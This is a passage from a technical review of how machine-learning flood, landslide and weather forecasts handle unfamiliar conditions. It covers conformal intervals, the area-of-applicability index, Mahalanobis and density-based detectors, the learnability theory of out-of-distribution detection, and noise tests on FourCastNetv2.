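HopCPT kept the target coverage with ranges a third narrower than the standard method's, although its coverage varied by about 4 percentage points between repeated runs. Setting the ranges from recent errors alone did worst, probably because a river can go from calm to flood within a day, while the latest errors are all still small. The coverage figures include all test days, and Auer and colleagues do not report floods separately in this comparison.

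In an unprecedented storm, HopCPT would still give weight to the most similar past days, however poor the match, because its weights always add up to 1. It draws its margin from past errors, so the margin can never exceed the largest error in its memory.

The theory behind HopCPT contains a version that does widen. Each past error gets a weight between 0 and 1 for its similarity to today, and the method adds one imaginary error of infinite size with a weight of 1. The infinite error's share of the total is

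1 / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ + 1)

When 99 past errors and the new storm each have a weight of 1, the new storm has 1% of the total weight, and a 90% bound is finite. If the storm is so unusual that each past error gets a weight of only 0.05, the storm's share rises to 17%. That is more than the 10% of outcomes that the bound may miss, so the bound becomes infinite. An engineer cannot use an infinite bound to decide how high to build a levee, but a forecaster can take it as a warning that past errors no longer justify any finite margin. The warning is only as good as the weights, which someone must set before the flood by measuring how much the storm differs from past ones.

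## Detecting that a model is outside its training distribution

An out-of-distribution detector compares a new case with the training data and warns the forecaster when the two differ too much, without relying on the model's own uncertainty range. Some detectors compare inputs, such as rain and slope angle, while others compare the values a network computes internally while making a forecast. "Out of distribution" here describes those inputs or internal values, whether or not the outcome breaks a record.

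### Range checks and gaps in the data

The simplest detector is a range check, which flags a case if any input is outside its training range. It takes almost no compute, and it would flag a 300 mm storm in a catchment whose largest recorded storm was 120 mm. But it misses unusual combinations of values that are each within range, such as the strong wind and high humidity that occurred together over Dubai in 2024.

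The convex hull detects new combinations of inputs when there are few inputs, but neither it nor a range check detects gaps inside the training data. Suppose a landslide model's training slopes are all at elevations below 500 m or above 2,000 m. A slope at 1,200 m passes a range check and may lie inside the hull, although the training data contain nothing like it. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, therefore measure the distance to the nearest training case, which grows in gaps as well as beyond the edges of the data.

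Raw distances from the training data can mislead, because inputs have different units and some barely affect the prediction. A storm could look novel only because of an input the model barely uses.

### The area of applicability

Meyer and Pebesma's dissimilarity index corrects for both problems. The analyst first rescales each input:

scaled value = importance × (value − training mean) / training standard deviation

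The importance comes from the trained model. For a random forest, it is the rise in squared error when the analyst shuffles that input's values at random. The distance between two cases is the square root of the summed squared differences between their scaled values, and the index is

DI = distance to the nearest training case / average distance between all pairs of training cases

In an invented landslide example, steepness has a standard deviation of 10° and an importance of 1, and rain has a standard deviation of 20 mm and an importance of 3. The average distance between training slopes is 3.8.

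| New slope, compared with its nearest training slope | Distance | DI |
|---|---|---|
| 20° steeper, same rain | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0.53 |
| Same steepness, 40 mm more rain | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1.58 |

Both slopes are two standard deviations from their nearest neighbour, but the extra rain counts three times as much because the model relies more on rain.

To set a threshold, Meyer and Pebesma calculate the index for every training case, using only neighbours from other cross-validation folds, and take the largest value after removing outliers. They treat a value as an outlier if it exceeds the 75th percentile by more than 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles are 0.10 and 0.30, values above 0.30 + 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.60 are outliers. If the largest remaining value is 0.60, the steeper slope is inside the area of applicability and the wetter one is outside.

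The area of applicability is where the cross-validation error should hold on average. Meyer and Pebesma tested this on 972 simulated maps of Europe. They calculated an artificial quantity from climate data, so they knew its true value everywhere, and trained random forests on 25 to 100 points. On average, the error inside the area matched the cross-validation error, and the error outside it was much larger. In one example with 50 training points, the cross-validation error was 0.08, and the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside it. The index had a correlation of 0.71 with the size of the error. Disagreement among the forest's trees, a common uncertainty estimate, followed a different pattern from the errors.

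The index was less good at grading cases inside the area. Meyer and Pebesma used it to estimate the error at each level of dissimilarity, and on average the estimates explained only 21% of the variation in the true error.

The simulations also favour the method, because the artificial quantity depended only on the climate inputs, so a lack of similar training data was the main source of error. In the preprint of the paper, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) expect a weaker link between dissimilarity and error where the inputs explain the outcome poorly. This applies to landslides, since a slope with familiar steepness and rain can fail because of weak soil that nobody measured. The preprint also includes an example in which dissimilarity rises steadily but the error does not.

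The area of applicability depends on how the analyst splits the data for cross-validation. In another simulation, 500 training points lay in 50 tight clusters. With random folds, the cross-validation error was 0.019 and the area was small. When Meyer and Pebesma held out whole clusters, the error rose to 0.036 and the area became much larger. The true errors inside the two areas were 0.022 and 0.046, so each estimate was roughly right for its own area. Predictions inside the area should therefore have about the stated error, which may still be large. A landslide mapper who uses random folds would get a low error estimate that holds only close to mapped slides.

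A single unusual training point can also place unfamiliar terrain inside the area of applicability, because the dissimilarity index uses only the nearest neighbour. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes software that also counts the training points within the threshold distance, which distinguishes predictions with one close precedent from those with many.

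Distances between inputs work less well for a river LSTM, whose inputs are a year of daily weather. If the same storm arrives one day later, nearly every large rain value moves to a different input, so the two input sequences are far apart even though the river responds almost identically. Weighting the inputs does not fix this.

### Distances inside a network

An LSTM condenses that year of weather into a few hundred hidden values, from which it calculates the flow. A detector can compare these with the hidden values from the training days. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance *D*, which takes account of how the values vary together:

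*D*² = (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)

Here *h* is the list of hidden values, *μ* is their average in training and Σ is the table of their variances and covariances. Suppose there are two hidden values, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The point (2, 2) fits this correlation and has a distance of 2.1. The point (2, −2) is just as far from the average on each value separately, but its distance is 8.9 because the two values rarely move in opposite directions.

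This detector cannot use information that the network has discarded. An LSTM's hidden values are bounded, so the Mahalanobis distance has a maximum however large the storm. In the Swiss LSTMs, the gates also often kept the rain signal out of the memory cells. If 300 mm and 1,000 mm of rain produce nearly the same hidden values, they also produce nearly the same distance. That distance is less likely to trigger a warning if training floods often pushed the cells equally far. A range check on the rain would flag both storms.

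*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses the hidden values of the weather model GenCast to check whether deliberately altered weather looks natural. GenCast makes a forecast by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The researchers record its hidden values at each step for the actual weather, an ordinary forecast of that weather, and the altered version, then measure how far the values for the forecast and the altered version are from those for the actual weather. A large deviation for the altered version would suggest unnatural weather, and the ordinary forecast shows how much deviation to expect from normal forecast errors. The check requires the weather that actually occurred, so it can assess an experiment afterwards but can't warn a forecaster beforehand.

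### Density models

A density model estimates how common each kind of input is in the training data, and a detector flags inputs with low density. However, density depends on the scale of measurement, so changing the scale can change which inputs look unusual. Suppose that rain on wet days follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 mm. The density is 0.090 at 1 mm and 0.014 at 20 mm, so the wetter day looks more unusual. If the analyst uses the logarithm of rain instead, each density is multiplied by the amount of rain, giving 0.09 and 0.27, and the drier day looks more unusual.

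*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that ranking cases by their density in the training data is the best possible detector if unfamiliar cases are spread evenly over the space. It also reports that using the density of a network's hidden values matched the best existing detectors. But someone still has to choose the scale, because cases spread evenly over millimetres of rain are not spread evenly over its logarithm.

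Input density also does not measure how hard the forecast is. Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, tested networks that predict fluid flow on several kinds of simulated flow. One kind had the highest input density, but the network's errors on it were large. Every detector they tried that used only the inputs failed on this task.

They instead score the input *x* together with the model's own prediction *ŷ*:

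log *p*(*x*, *ŷ*) = log *p*(*x*) + log *p*(*ŷ* | *x*)

The first term is low for unusual inputs, and the second is low when the prediction is an unusual outcome for that input. Raonić and colleagues train a separate diffusion model on pairs of inputs and true outcomes to estimate both terms together. A model with a small average error can make large errors only where cases are rare, which leads to a rough bound:

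error ≤ small constant / *p*(*x*, *ŷ*)

They call this argument heuristic because it assumes, among other things, that the density estimate is accurate. By this argument, the error is small where the density is high, but it may be large or small where the density is low.

On the fluid flows, this score correctly separated accurate from inaccurate predictions in 94.7% of cases, compared with about 79% for four other scores based on the same diffusion model. In another test, which is close to hazard forecasting, Raonić and colleagues trained a network on data from 2016 to 2021 to forecast humidity over South America 12 hours ahead, and tested it on four regions in 2023.

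| Region | Forecasts | Joint density |
|---|---|---|
| South America | Best | High |
| Australia and Oceania | Moderate | Slightly lower, mostly flagged |
| Africa | Poor | Low, all flagged |
| Asia | Poor | Low, all flagged |

In the humidity test, the detector separated badly forecast cases from well forecast ones with an AUC of 0.992. This is weak evidence that it detects errors, because the unfamiliar regions were also the badly forecast ones. A detector that recognised only South American weather would also have scored well. The fluid test is more convincing because familiarity did not always match accuracy there. Neither test includes an extreme beyond the training range.

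### A weather model started from noise

Forecasters who rely on a forecast's appearance instead of a detector risk missing a bad one, as *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues, 2025) shows. The researchers gave Nvidia's FourCastNetv2 distorted starting weather and ran it for 84 hours in six-hour steps.

One experiment started from the ERA5 weather of 13 September 2018, when Hurricane Florence was approaching the US coast. It added random noise to all 73 variables at every grid point and repeated each noise level 30 times. With noise of up to 10% of a variable's standard deviation, the forecast track stayed about as accurate as without noise. From 20% the track error grew, but even at 50% the storm moved in roughly the right direction. The forecast storm was too weak and faded too early at every noise level, including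 zero. An input detector could not have warned of these intensity errors, since nothing was wrong with the unperturbed input.

In another experiment, researchers replaced the model's entire initial atmosphere with random numbers, scaled to match the spread of the ERA5 data. Most values were therefore individually plausible and would have passed a range check. After 84 hours, most variables had turned into smooth fields that looked like weather, but surface pressure stayed mostly random and some relative humidity values were outside the possible range of 0 to 100%. Someone looking only at the sea-level pressure map would have seen nothing wrong.

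The model was much more sensitive to noise with a nonzero mean. When Lizerbram and colleagues added such noise, the forecasts often became nonsense within a few steps. They suspect this happens because the model standardises its inputs with fixed averages. The shifts were also very large. Even the smallest, 2% of a variable's mean, would change sea-level pressure by about 20 hPa everywhere on Earth.

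Realistic changes in the average climate seem to degrade forecasts less. Lizerbram and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rackow and colleagues, who started three AI weather models from states of a cooler pre-industrial climate and a warmer future one. Their forecasts were still skilful but biased towards the climate of the training data.

### Novel is not the same as wrong

The evidence on floods and weather includes every combination of familiar or novel events with accurate or wrong forecasts.

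| | Accurate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Ordinary days, on which AI weather models mostly beat HRES | Sixty-six flood days in the Swiss LSTMs' own training data, all above the networks' ceiling |
| Novel | Many heat records of 2022, and the rain over Dubai in 2024 | Synthetic Swiss storms, for which the LSTMs never forecast more than 60 mm per day |

For heat and rain, "novel" means that the outcome was beyond the local record, so an input detector might have flagged nothing.

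Novel cases that a model forecasts accurately would produce false alarms. A forecaster who distrusted every forecast above the local record would have rejected GraphCast's forecast of the Dubai rain, which relied on similar storms elsewhere (translocation), and the well-calibrated forecasts of record heat that Wessel and colleagues found in AI ensembles.

The Swiss LSTMs would have passed the same rule. Their training data reach 183 mm per day, so a forecast of 60 mm per day is high but unremarkable, and it would not show that the true flow might be several times larger.

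The 66 flood days are the hardest case for input detectors because they were in the training data. A training case has a dissimilarity index of zero, since its nearest training case is itself, but the networks could not output flows as high as those on the flood days. A density model might do better, because such days made up only about 0.01% of the data. The operational GraphCast also forecast many 2020 records too weakly, although its training data included that year.

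A detector that is good at telling new data from training data may still fail to pick out bad forecasts. The right test is to plot each case's error against its detector score, as Raonić and colleagues did, and count the large errors the detector missed and the good predictions it flagged. For floods, the missed errors matter most because they can lead to deaths, while a false alarm leads to some unnecessary preparation.

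Novelty detectors can still provide useful evidence of error. On the maps of Europe, the average error was much larger outside the area of applicability. How useful the detectors are depends on the model. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that the equations in physics-based models have no special boundary at a historical record. A learned model may have a limit at the record, beyond it, or well below it, as the Swiss LSTMs did.

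### When detection is possible in principle

A detector usually has to learn from familiar cases alone, because nobody has examples of every unfamiliar one. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) works out when this can succeed for classifiers that should label familiar cases correctly and flag all others. Detection counts as learnable if a method's error approaches the lowest possible error as the training data grow, for every kind of unfamiliar data under consideration.

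*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) proves that detection is not learnable if the unfamiliar data could be anything. The main obstacle is overlap, where the same input can occur in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Suppose a detector should flag storms that fall after a wildfire has stripped a hillside, but its only input is rain, which looks the same before and after the fire. If a share *α* of storms come after the fire, a detector that never warns is wrong for a share *α* of storms, and one that always warns is wrong for a share 1 − *α*. The best choice depends on *α*, which can't be estimated from data from before the fire.

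Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that any learnable problem must satisfy:

lowest combined error = (1 − *α*) × lowest error on familiar cases + *α* × lowest error on unfamiliar cases

In the wildfire example, never warning gives no errors on familiar cases, and always warning gives none on unfamiliar ones, so the right side of the condition is zero. But no single detector can avoid both kinds of error. When *α* is 0.5, the lowest combined error is 50%, so the condition fails.

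Even when familiar and unfamiliar data never overlap, fully connected neural networks can learn to detect every possible kind of unfamiliar data only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The results are better when the unfamiliar data are restricted, for instance to images with clearly different content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that no detector will work everywhere and that different problems need different ones. Their 2024 paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extends the theory to the AUC and again includes impossibility results.

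Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find this picture too pessimistic, since detectors work reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, which requires one amount of data to be enough for all cases, from non-uniform learnability, which lets the amount vary by case. Several problems that are not learnable under the uniform definition are learnable under the non-uniform one. This advances the theory, but a forecaster who doesn't know which case applies still doesn't know how much data is enough. Neither definition helps with the wildfire, where the detector needs another input, such as a satellite map of burned ground.

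### Tests on images and text

Most research on out-of-distribution detectors uses image classifiers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that the common methods don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution from the training data. Distances between hidden values show whether the input produces unusual features, and a classifier's confidence shows whether it can choose between its known labels.

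In one test, a network trained on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was given pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the training classes with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Telling the training classes apart did not require features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the network produced similar hidden values for both. A river LSTM that discards extra rain has the same problem, because its hidden values for an extreme storm resemble those for a smaller one.

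Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, to find the best result that any detector could get from the hidden values. Larger models gave better results, but on a difficult test set the error was still more than 5% even with the largest model, which was pretrained on images from across the internet. The Mahalanobis distance did much worse than the classifier, mostly because it gave weight to irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful features raised its AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the useful features were different for each kind of unfamiliar image.

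Confidence-based scores missed most unfamiliar images in one set of tests. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, but more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed, averaged over 14 vision models and several test sets.

Li and colleagues found the same with text. They took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which was 96% accurate on familiar examples. With the same kind of threshold, more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets passed as familiar. They count these as failures, but one of the datasets, SNLI, poses the same task with the same three labels. The test measures novelty rather than error, so a warning that scores as correct would be a false alarm for a user if the model answers SNLI questions well.

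In an image test by Raonić and colleagues, a detector responded to errors on familiar data. The classifier was trained on plenty of cat images but labelled fewer than 60% of cats correctly, and the detector's joint density score for cats was low. However, the score includes the classifier's label probabilities, so it partly reflects the classifier's confidence. The method was less accurate on brain scans, with an AUC of 0.81.

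Another approach is to train a model to be uncertain on a set of examples from outside its training distribution. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection on most of their tests but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered images. They conclude that developers need to decide whether a model should handle unfamiliar cases or flag them. Most flood forecasters would want a model that handles them, because a good estimate of a flood's height is much more useful than a warning that the flood is unlike any before.

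### What floods and weather offer that other fields lack

Hazard researchers can often measure whether a flagged forecast was wrong. A river gauge records the flood a few days after the forecast, and weather data cover the globe every few hours, so researchers can check a detector's warnings against forecast errors in thousands of cases. Landslides are an exception because their records are much poorer. Raonić and colleagues used about 64 measured outcomes from the new conditions to turn their density score into an estimate of error size. A weather service could collect that many ordinary cases quickly, but record floods are too rare.

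A hazard model's inputs and outputs have physical units and limits. More rain on the same ground should not produce less flow, and relative humidity cannot be negative. Such rules catch errors whether or not the input is novel. Before an LSTM goes into use, an engineer can feed it increasingly large storms and note where its forecasts level off. If they level off at 60 mm per day, a forecast of 55 should be read as "55 or more". Pixels and words have no comparable scale, and there is no simple rule for how much a classifier's output should change as a picture becomes more unusual.

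Finally, hazard forecasters can often compare a learned model with a different kind of model. In the largest synthetic Swiss storms, the hybrid's forecasts kept rising with the rain while the LSTMs' levelled off. A gap that wide is a warning even though no flood was measured, and an ensemble of LSTMs would not have shown it. The second model has to differ in structure or training data. Zhang and colleagues found that separately developed AI weather models tend to miss the same record-breaking events. Many image and language models also learn from similar data, so agreement between them is weak reassurance.

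When models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The physics-based model is not always the better one. For example, IFS-ENS gave a worse forecast than the AI ensembles shortly before the July 2022 heatwave reached London.
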